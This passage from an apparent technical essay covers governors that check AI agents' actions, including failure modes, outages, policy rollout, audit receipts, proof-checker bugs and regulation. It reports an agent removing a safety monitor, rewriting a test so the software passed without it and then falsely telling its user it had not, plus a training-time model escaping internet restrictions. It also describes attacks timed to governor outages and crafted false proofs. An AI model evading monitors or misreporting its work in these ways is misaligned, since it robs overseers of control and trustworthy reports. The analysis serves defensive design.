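Current products follow this design only in part. According to OpenAI, Auto-review doesn't change the sandbox's settings or review routine actions inside it. But the model can grant an agent's request to act outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits hold only as long as the model refuses exceptions. Claude Code applies users' permission rules before the classifier, but actions that those rules allow never reach the classifier. In Auto Mode, Anthropic sets aside the broadest of these allow rules, such as one that allows any Python program. Its "hard denies" cover actions that the classifier must never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but the classifier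 still has to recognise those actions.

A model can also supply facts to the fixed rules. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a classifier could identify what an action means, and that the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right. A company can reduce that dependence by letting the model change labels only to make them more restrictive. If the model is allowed to mark a file as confidential but never as public, its mistakes can block legitimate actions but can't loosen the policy.

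For refunds, code would enforce the 100-dollar limit on each refund and a limit on the daily total, and a model would read the email to judge whether the lamp arrived broken. In the earlier example, an agent did harm through permitted actions on 1 request in 1,000. If the model missed 17 percent of those cases, the share of real overstepping that Auto Mode missed, the harm would fall to about 1 request in 6,000. Even when the model was wrong, the company could lose at most 100 dollars on one refund.

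## What happens when the governor fails or is changed?

A governor can do harm even if every verdict it returns is correct. Each action it guards must wait for a verdict, so if the governor crashes, the company's agents either stop working (the governor fails closed) or continue unchecked (it fails open).

### Stop or carry on?

For refunds, failing open may cost less than failing closed, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden refund in 1 of every 100 requests. Each forbidden refund costs the company 50 dollars, and each delayed legitimate refund costs it 1 dollar in staff time and goodwill. During an outage, failing open costs 50 cents per request on average, and failing closed costs 99 cents.

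The calculation assumes that the agent behaves as usual while the governor is down. But an attacker who controls the agent can wait for an outage, or cause one with an input that crashes the governor, and then issue as many refunds as possible without the daily limit that normally caps the loss. Failing closed is therefore safer for payments, deletions and any other action that an attacker might want and that can wait an hour.

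Blocking every action when the governor fails, known as failing closed, is dangerous if some of those actions prevent harm. Suppose a hospital's agent reads laboratory results and pages the doctor on call when a patient's potassium reaches a dangerous level. If the governor crashes and fails closed, the doctor isn't paged and the patient could die, whereas an unnecessary page would only waste a few minutes. But if the same agent also prescribes drugs, letting a wrong prescription through could kill a patient too. The hospital should therefore decide what happens to each kind of action when the governor fails. For example, it could let pages through and send prescriptions to a person for review.

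### Three outages

The next three failures each began in a component that protects other systems, though none involved a governor for AI agents. The operators explained in detail what went wrong.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added code for new quota checks on 29 May and released it region by region. The code caused no problems at first because no policy triggered it yet. Two weeks later, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted worldwide.

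Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had disabled the new checks everywhere, using an off switch they had already built. One large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour.

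Releasing the code gradually did not protect against the data that triggered it. An agent's governor can have the same weakness if its operators test new versions of the engine for weeks but treat a policy edit as data that needs no such testing. The edit may cause the engine to run code that no earlier policy used.

CrowdStrike's sensor is software that watches computers for attacks. The company sends it new detection rules as data files. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule about messages between Windows programs. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the automated tests used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The first four rules sent to customers did not use that field either, and they worked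 as expected, according to the company's preliminary review.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. A validator checks such updates before release, but it was built on the assumption that the sensor would receive 21 values, so it approved the rule. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Because the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer. More than 8 million Windows systems went into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

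CrowdStrike's validator had checked the update against an incorrect description of the sensor. Cedar's developers use differential testing to guard against this kind of mismatch between a description and the software it describes. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule in the component that will interpret it, and releases rules in stages.

Cloudflare passes visitors' requests to its customers' websites and filters out unwanted traffic. Its bot filter scores each request with a machine-learning model, which reads a list of features from a file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to keep up with new attacks. On 18 November 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), a change to a database's permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The duplicates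 pushed the file past that limit, and the filter failed.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its software. The newer one returned errors for all traffic that depended on the filter, so in effect it failed closed. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots also blocked real visitors. The second failure could be harder to notice in a governor, because the governor would still return verdicts.

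Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The diagnosis took time partly because only some of the database had the new permissions at first, so the network sometimes received good files and sometimes bad ones. It kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel during the outage, which made it hard for them to change their own settings.

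In all three outages, an unhandled error determined how the system failed, and nobody had deliberately chosen between failing open and failing closed. All three companies had also sent the harmful data everywhere at once, so they had no time to notice a problem in one place and protect the rest. Cloudflare already released its software in stages, but its configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds (InfoQ, 2026).

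Google responded by planning to make Service Control's checks fail open. That seems sensible for quota checks, since a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does limited damage, but it would be reckless for authorisation checks, because strangers could read customers' data.

Cloudflare now prefers a third option, which it calls "fail stale". If a new configuration is unreadable, the software keeps using the last one that worked. If there isn't one, each product fails open or closed, whichever does less harm, and the bot filter fails open. Failing stale would suit a governor that receives a broken policy. But the old policy may still grant a permission that the new one was meant to withdraw, so the old policy should expire after a while. Failing stale also doesn't help when the engine itself is down.

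### Malfunctions in safeguards for AI

Safeguards for AI have since failed in similar ways. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) reports that a configuration change on 27 February 2026 disrupted a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. Customers received more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers restored the previous configuration. The affected products included Google's own customer-support agent. The filter's failure thus disrupted agents that depended on it, although a safety filter is not quite a governor that authorises tool calls.

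A safeguard can also fail to stop something it should. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the timeline. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and the staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually two and a half hours later.

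In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job receives an ID, which it must send with every request for output from a model. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once Control Room has received an order to stop a job, it refuses all further requests from that job. OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers constantly change their experiments' code, while all the experiments share a few ways of running a model. If Control Room is unavailable, every request fails, which a company can accept more easily for research than for a service with paying customers.

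OpenAI says that a job's output ends within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent authorisations so that Control Room can handle the volume of requests. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

A figure like this is useful because anyone with access can test it by stopping harmless jobs at random and timing their last output. Operators of other governors could publish their own. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measurements for robots, such as how long a person takes to override one and how often an upgrade has to be rolled back.

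The 35 seconds cover only the last stage, though. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time, and programs it has already started may keep running. In the September case, 18 minutes passed before anyone looked at the alert. Even if the reviewer had ordered a stop as soon as they looked, Control Room's delay would have been about 3 percent of the total delay.

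### Trying out a new policy

AWS offers a log-only mode for Dogwood rules that lets operators see what a new policy would do before it can block anything. The engine evaluates each real action under the new policy and records the verdict, while the old policy still decides whether to allow the action.

The log can be misleading when a rule depends on past actions. Suppose a company tries out a rule that denies any transfer that would bring the total of completed transfers above 5,000 dollars, and an agent makes four transfers, one after another:

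| Transfer | Total in log-only mode | Logged verdict | Total if enforced | Real verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| $2,000 | $4,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | Deny | $6,000 | Deny |
| $1,000 | $7,000 | Deny | $5,000 | Allow |

In log-only mode, the third transfer goes ahead despite the logged denial, so it counts when the governor checks the fourth. The log therefore shows two denials where enforcement would cause only one. The log also doesn't show how agents would respond to being blocked, such as by giving up, asking for approval or looking for another route.

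A company can get quicker results by replaying past actions under the new policy and reviewing those where the outcome differs. If it wants to raise its refund limit from 100 to 150 dollars, for example, it can replay last month's requests, list every refund that the old limit stopped and the new one would allow, and check how many were legitimate. The replay won't show any change in behaviour, since customers who learn of the new limit may start asking for 149 dollars.

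OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. In July 2026, it replayed a small set of deployments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access.

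Replays like this only test a governor that is switched on. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident also went well, but Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that the original incident began during evaluations in which the company was not running such monitors. A better monitor would not have helped there unless it had also been turned on.

### Releasing it and taking it back

After these trials, operators can enforce the new policy for a small share of agents and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes this way and automatically restores the old version if errors rise. For some products, customers on free plans receive changes first.

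Gradual release limits outages and mass false blocks, but it is much less effective at catching rare missed violations. Suppose the new policy goes to 1 percent of the fleet of 1,000 agents that handle a million requests a day. Those ten agents make about seven requests a minute, so a policy that crashes the engine or blocks everything will be obvious within minutes. But if the policy wrongly allows one forbidden action per 100,000 requests, that will happen only about once every ten days in the first stage, and nobody may notice because a missed violation does not produce an error message. Finding these violations still depends on proofs and tests.

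Speed also matters when a change is urgent, such as a rule that blocks a stolen credential. But even an urgent rule should probably run on a small group for a few minutes first. A rule meant to affect only one credential could still do wider damage if it contains an error. In Google's outage, blank fields caused the damage, regardless of what the policy was meant to do.

When a company adds or changes a Dogwood rule about past events, AWS ends all active sessions because their recorded history no longer matches the rules. The next request in each session fails, and a new session starts with an empty history. A customer who has already moved $45,000 under a $50,000 limit can then move another $50,000. An approval from ten minutes ago is also lost, so a legitimate transfer may fail. A company that often changes its rules should keep running totals of transfers somewhere that survives the change.

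Adding the first rule of this kind to an engine can also cause an outage, because AWS then rejects every request that lacks a session ID. A new rule about transfers could therefore stop an agent that only issues refunds. AWS also warns that enforcement of these rules fails if the gateway lacks a certain permission. Operators should check on a test system whether this failure blocks actions or lets them through.

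If a new policy is wrong, the operators need to restore the old one quickly. They can do this only if the governor can still receive updates, which is doubtful when its computer is stuck in a restart loop. Ten days after CrowdStrike's faulty update, about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again.

An attacker may also want to bring back an old policy, because it may contain a hole that the company has since closed. A digital signature does not prevent this, since the old policy carries a valid one. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes releasing safety rules in signed, numbered batches, together with the test results that justify them, and checking for unauthorised returns to earlier versions. One way to allow legitimate returns is to reissue the old rules under a new, higher number, which only someone with the signing key can do. Malomgré and Simoens have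 built a working demonstration in two simulated settings but do not yet have evidence for every use they propose.

### Decision records that others can replay

Restoring the old policy does not recover refunds that the new one wrongly allowed. To find them, the company needs to know which version of the policy was used for each request.

An ordinary log may contain this information, but whoever controls the log can change it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes signed "governance receipts" instead. Each receipt contains the proposed action, the verdict, and the version numbers of the rules that applied. It also contains a hash of the owner's rules, a short code computed from their text that would change if even one character did. Both the agent and the governor sign the receipt, which goes into a store where entries can be added but not changed.

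An auditor who doubts a verdict can then check it without access to the agent:

1. Verify both signatures.
2. Obtain the rules and confirm that their hash matches the receipt.
3. Evaluate the recorded action under those rules.
4. Compare the result with the recorded verdict.

A mismatch at the last step means the governor did not apply the rules correctly. But if the auditor uses the same engine, any bug in it will produce the same wrong verdict again. A second implementation, such as Cedar's Lean model, would be a better check.

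The auditor also needs the history the governor used if the rule is about past events. If a language model made the decision, a replay may return a different verdict even when nothing is wrong.

A valid receipt doesn't show that the action was described correctly, and an action that bypassed the governor has no receipt. A company can look for such actions by comparing its receipts with records that someone else keeps. Every refund on the payment provider's statement, for example, should have a matching receipt. Kaul and colleagues also assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys, since a thief could produce receipts for decisions the governor never made.

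### Who may change the policy?

Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof applies to people as well as to the agent. A sales team that wants faster refunds has a reason to raise the refund limit, so it should be able to request a change but not approve one. Malomgré and Simoens separate the roles of finding flaws, confirming them and preparing corrections. AI agents may fill these roles, but people can still control the rules' thresholds and approve each release.

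Kaul and colleagues divide authority differently, with a governor that combines the agent's permissions, the owner's rules and the rules of the website or service the agent uses. It applies the strictest of the three verdicts, so no party can loosen a limit that another has set. This protects each party when another is too permissive, but any one party can wrongly block an action on its own.

Emergencies need an exception. Cloudflare uses its own security products to control its engineers' access, so an outage of those products can lock out the people who have to repair them. Previously, only a few engineers had emergency access, and only to a few tools. The company has since created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. Because each backup also bypasses the normal controls, a governor's emergency access should be open to people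 but not to agents, leave a record that its users cannot alter, and expire soon after use.

The separation becomes harder to maintain when agents write the governor's code. Help Net Security reports that in one case of weakened monitoring at OpenAI, an agent removed the monitor and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence, so the software would pass its tests because the monitor was missing. The agent then wrongly told its user that it had not removed the monitor. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

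OpenAI has since instructed Auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-review will sometimes miss these attempts, so it would be safer if the agents' credentials also didn't let them alter the monitor or its tests. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for every category of work, which is a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to terminate work that doesn't meet this requirement.

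Agents can still help check the governor. At Cloudflare, AI reviewers compare every code change with the company's engineering rules, and a person does an extra review of any change that may break one. One rule prohibits the coding shortcut behind the November outage. If an AI reviewer misses a mistake, the company is no worse off than before, as long as people keep checking as carefully as they did. But an agent with the power to approve changes could let a mistake through on its own.

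An agent can also safely draft a policy if a solver or Lean checks the draft against invariants that the agent cannot change. If the agent can edit both the policy and the invariants, it can make any policy pass by weakening the invariants, much as OpenAI's agent did with the test.

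## Where does the chain of checking end?

Lean can check a policy that an agent has drafted, but Lean is also a program and may have bugs. A second program could check Lean, but then someone would have to check that program too. This regress is harmless as long as each new checker leaves less to trust than before; otherwise, adding one achieves nothing.

### Checking a proof is easier than finding it

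The technical answer is to end the chain with a program small enough for people to examine in full. Anderson required a reference monitor to be this small too.

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. One rule is that B follows once "if A then B" and A have both been proved. Suppose A is "a forbid rule applies to this request" and B is "the engine denies this request". The checker finds the two earlier results, confirms that they have the right form, and accepts B. This check doesn't depend on how the proof was found or what the statements mean.

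Lean's developers call this checker the kernel. People and language models write proofs in a more convenient language, with commands that search for the missing steps. Those commands are large programs and may have bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce. A wrong proof therefore only wastes time, so a language model could write Tether's proofs without anyone having to trust it.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two designs. In the LCF architecture, which comes from a 1970s proof assistant, only the kernel can create an object that counts as a theorem. The de Bruijn criterion requires a system to write out complete proofs that a separate, simple program can check. Lean can export such proofs, so anyone who doubts its kernel can check them with another program.

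### What remains trusted

Even a governor with a machine-checked proof depends on several things that the proof does not cover:

| Part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The statement proved | It leaves out a case that matters |
| The logic | Its rules contradict each other |
| The proof checker | It accepts a false proof |
| The compiler | The compiled engine behaves differently from its source code |
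| The operating system | It gives the engine wrong data, or lets another program alter its memory |
| The hardware | A faulty chip returns a wrong result |

A guide by the developer ammkrn shows that relying on a running program means trusting more components than relying on a theorem does. A theorem requires trusting only the logic, the checker and whatever compiled the checker. A program written in Lean also requires trusting Lean's compiler, which translates the program into C, and a second compiler that turns the C into machine code.

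The logic is probably the least of these worries. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a proof of safety needs only a consistent logic, meaning one that never proves a contradiction. If the statement "this governor never allows a forbidden action" were false, some finite run would violate it, and the logic could prove by calculation that the run happens. If the logic also proved the statement, it would contradict itself.

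Consistency is still an assumption. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger logic can prove it, but then people have to trust the stronger logic. The chain of proofs therefore ends with a logic that people accept without a proof of its consistency, because long use and study have revealed no contradiction in it.

A careless proof can make the list of trusted parts longer. Some proofs need a long calculation that the kernel would perform slowly, so Lean has a shortcut called native_decide that runs the calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that the proof then depends on the whole compiler, and that compiler bugs have already produced proofs of false statements. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, so a company can reject proofs that use the shortcut.

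### A fault that is not in the source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler can hide a fault that appears in no source code:

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password known to him.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this. He therefore added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
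3. He compiled this version, installed it, and restored the original source code.

From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but anyone who recompiled the compiler got another compromised one. A compiler like this could make a governor approve every refund to a particular account, even if the governor's source code and proofs were flawless.

David A. Wheeler's reply, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), uses a second compiler from an independent source. Suppose a company suspects compiler A and also has an unrelated compiler B. It compiles A's source code with B. The result, A1, contains different machine code from A because B translates differently, but it should do the same job. The company then compiles A's source code with A1. If A is clean, the output should match, byte for byte, what A produces from its own source code. If A contains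 Thompson's trick, the two will differ.

The method requires compilation to be repeatable and B not to contain the same trick as A, though B may have many other faults. So instead of trusting A, the company only has to trust that nobody has compromised A and B in matching ways.

Another option is to prove the compiler correct, as a French team did with a C compiler called CompCert. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in all of them. The bugs in CompCert were in parts without a proof, and the researchers found no wrong translation by the proved parts in about six years of processor time.

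### Bugs around the proofs

Verified systems in general show a similar pattern. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent months looking for bugs in three formally verified systems that coordinate several computers, and reported the results in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16:

- Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system.
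- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools. One tool counted a crash of its prover as a successful proof, so it failed open.

None of the 16 bugs found were in the protocols that the proofs covered, but some could crash a server or give a client wrong results. Cedar's security flaws in 2026 were also in software around the verified model.

A dispute over cryptographic software in February 2026 was about this difference. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries that CE Labs advertises as verified. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Both statements can be true if the bugs are in unverified parts of the libraries, but customers run those parts too.

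### Bugs in the proof checker

The checker can also be wrong. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a soundness bug is one that makes a kernel accept a false statement. A single false statement is enough to ruin everything, because any other statement follows logically from a contradiction. Such bugs are rare, but Lean's developers fixed at least five routes to a false proof between July and September 2026:

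| Fixed | What the checker did wrong | Who found it | Would another checker have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Accepted definitions containing undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended procedure for untrusted proofs already stopped it |
| 28 July | Skipped a check on unused parts of some data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Only an up-to-date one |
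| 14 September | Gave answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | OpenAI, with internal models | Yes, a checker called nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 14 September | Treated "cannot tell" as "no" and skipped a safeguard | OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 14 September | Let a counter overflow, which corrupted memory | OpenAI, with internal models | Yes, if it did not run on Lean's own software |

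The details come from release notes by Lean (2026), including Lean's notice of the second bug and Lean's account of the last three.

The second bug is the most instructive. On 25 July, Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately in a different language. According to the postmortem skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel never inspected one part of the proof, and the proof's author had filled that part with something nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after receiving a report with a minimal example.

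Knight and Leveson's programs failed together because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Here, a person or a model built an input that exploited a different fault in each checker. So two checkers with no fault in common can still fail together if an attacker can choose the proof. The second checker still made the attack harder, because the attack required two bugs instead of one.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

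Many alternative checkers now exist. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026, some of them variants of one another. Nine entries accepted at least one of the arena's 97 invalid proofs, and six of those nine accepted the same one, so mistakes coincide here too. The official checker made no errors on the arena's valid and invalid proofs. It verified Cedar's proofs, which are among the valid ones, in about two and a half minutes, and 22 other entries also accepted them.

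### When the author of the proof is an adversary

OpenAI's three routes all require a deliberately constructed input. A team writing honest proofs about its own governor is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, so these discoveries are no reason to doubt the theorems about Cedar.

The risk is greater if an agent writes the proof and benefits from its acceptance. In 2022, Paulson imagined a contractor who is paid to deliver a verified operating system and fakes part of the proof. He thought that designing proof assistants against this kind of fraud smacked of paranoia. Four years later, Lean's manual has a procedure for high-risk cases and names unaligned AI as one of them:

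1. Someone writes the statement to prove in an environment that the proof's author cannot reach.
2. A tool called comparator runs the author's files inside a sandbox and exports the finished proof.
3. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the proof is about the original statement, then has the kernel check every step. It can also run a second checker.

The first step prevents an agent from proving an easier statement than the one the company asked for. The second protects the kernel from hostile code in the author's files, but the sandbox must then be trusted too. According to Lean's instructions for comparator, the current sandbox has a vulnerability that users have to guard against until a new version of Linux fixes it.

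A governor could also receive proofs while it is running. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs into its core, and a user could attach a proof that a program is safe. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for such proofs that has itself been proved sound. Its developers ran Keel and an older checker, which had not been proved sound, on about 64 million altered proofs. Keel never crashed, but the older checker had several bugs, and a 180-byte proof could make it read from an invalid address inside the operating system. These tests checked assumptions behind Keel's soundness proof, such as how the compiled code behaves on a real machine.

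### What AI changes

AI greatly reduces the labor needed to produce proofs. The verification of seL4, a small operating-system core, had taken about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof by 2009. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) cites a project in which an AI assistant helped produce about 7,800 lines in 96 hours. That project could adapt an existing proof, so the comparison overstates the savings from AI. In another project the paper describes, the assistant handled individual cases and repairs while a human researcher supplied the decisive ideas. But cost was a main reason companies proved so little about their software, and it is falling quickly. Parallel coding agents took six weeks to move CompCert to Lean, according to *CompCert4Lean* (2026).

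AI also finds faults that experts have missed. HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a large computing budget. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

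Years of expert review without finding a flaw are therefore weaker evidence than they used to seem, and few governors have had anything like two years of public review. But HAWK's security depended on an unproven belief that a certain mathematical problem is hard, so its case is evidence about the limits of review and not of proof. A new attack cannot overturn a correct proof that an engine lets forbid rules win.

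Attackers can use the same models, so a company should search its own governor for faults first and repeat the search whenever better models appear. A search that finds no faults is also stronger evidence than it used to be that there are none, provided the model is good at finding this kind of fault.

### Does each step leave less to trust?

Suppose an engine has a 10 percent chance of containing a critical fault, and its developers then prove it correct. A fault can now survive only if the statement they proved doesn't cover it, or if the proof checker or compiler lets it through. If the chance of a gap in the statement is 2 percent and the chance of a checker or compiler failure is 0.1 percent, the total is at most 2.1 percent. Adding a second checker and a second compiler might reduce the 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent and the total to at most 2.01 percent, and adding a third checker and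 compiler could then remove no more than the remaining 0.01 percentage points.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found. The regress doesn't defeat the purpose of checking, because each step replaces a broad question with a narrower one. Whether an agent will behave is an open-ended question, while a kernel only applies a fixed set of rules. People who use Lean for other purposes also help find the kernel's bugs. After a step or two, most of the remaining doubt is about the statement being proved and whether it matches the real world, which another checker can't resolve.

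Someone therefore has to judge whether the company has proved the right thing, and the people who built the governance layer are poorly placed to do it.

### Assessors with access and authority

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a refund agent, the main claim might be that no customer receives more than 100 dollars without a person's approval. It depends on at least three others:

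| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the governor | A comparison of the payment provider's statement with the governor's records |
| The engine applies the policy correctly | Proofs and differential tests |
| The policy covers everything the company means by a refund | A review by the finance staff |

Laying out the argument makes gaps easier to find. An assessor might ask whether store credit counts as a refund, and so find a gap that no proof about the engine would reveal.

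An assurance case can also become paperwork, even with an independent reviewer, if the people involved lack the time or willingness to look for faults. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, partly because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The independent adviser had approved the safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports properly.

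IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets more definite requirements for each of its four safety integrity levels. A system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail on up to 1 in 10 demands at level 1, but on fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4. The standard also requires more independent assessors at higher levels, from someone who did not work on the system at level 1 to a separate organisation at level 4. Assessors must have access to the people, documents and equipment involved, and can recommend rejection.

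The standard also addresses how strictly software tools must themselves be checked. It classifies them by the harm they could do, and treats a compiler, which can put a fault into the product, more strictly than a testing tool, which can only fail to reveal one. By that logic, a proof checker belongs with the testing tools.

Assessors of AI governors are rarely in this position. METR could find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI gave it access, but it had no authority to make the company fix them. Uninvited outsiders may get less cooperation. Symbolic Software says that CE Labs blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, though this is one side's version of a bitter dispute.

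In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) also proposes duties for the governor's operators. Anyone who runs a component that can block actions should publish its error bounds, log its decisions and let people appeal. In his example, an agent asks to let an office warm up on a summer afternoon to save electricity. The governor predicts a temperature of 27.5 degrees, with a declared margin of error of 1 degree. It refuses because the true temperature could reach 28.5, above the building's legal-style limit of 28. The agent then submits a milder plan with a predicted temperature of 26.9 degrees, and the governor accepts it. If the agent's operator disputes the refusal, independent reviewers examine it using the governor's record of past errors, and the operator receives compensation if the governor was at fault.

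Agents can learn to exploit published error bounds, as Ghoroghi acknowledges. Appeals work better against false blocks than against missed violations, because these seldom give anyone a reason to complain. An assessor therefore has to look for missed violations directly.

### What the law requires

The law requires less of most governors than IEC 61508 would. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their use, and a refund agent would usually fall outside its high-risk category. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, must keep automatic logs, declare the system's accuracy and enable a person to intervene or stop the system. An amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028.

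A governor made of ordinary code is probably not an AI system under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act's duties would still apply to it indirectly if it is part of a high-risk system. But for many of these systems, the provider is allowed to do the assessment itself, so no outsider needs to examine the governor. Ghoroghi observes that the Act does not explicitly provide for assurance of a component that checks other agents' actions while they run.

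The main federal guidance in the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. It recommends testing and independent review but sets no maximum error rate for a component that blocks actions. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The law does not apply to a shop that uses such a model to handle refunds.

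Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is written specifically for agents. It advises companies to limit each agent's tools and permissions, decide which actions need a person's approval, test agents before release and monitor them afterwards. It also asks companies to check whether human approval still works in practice, since people may come to trust the agent too readily. The framework is voluntary too, and each company decides how much evidence it needs that its controls work.
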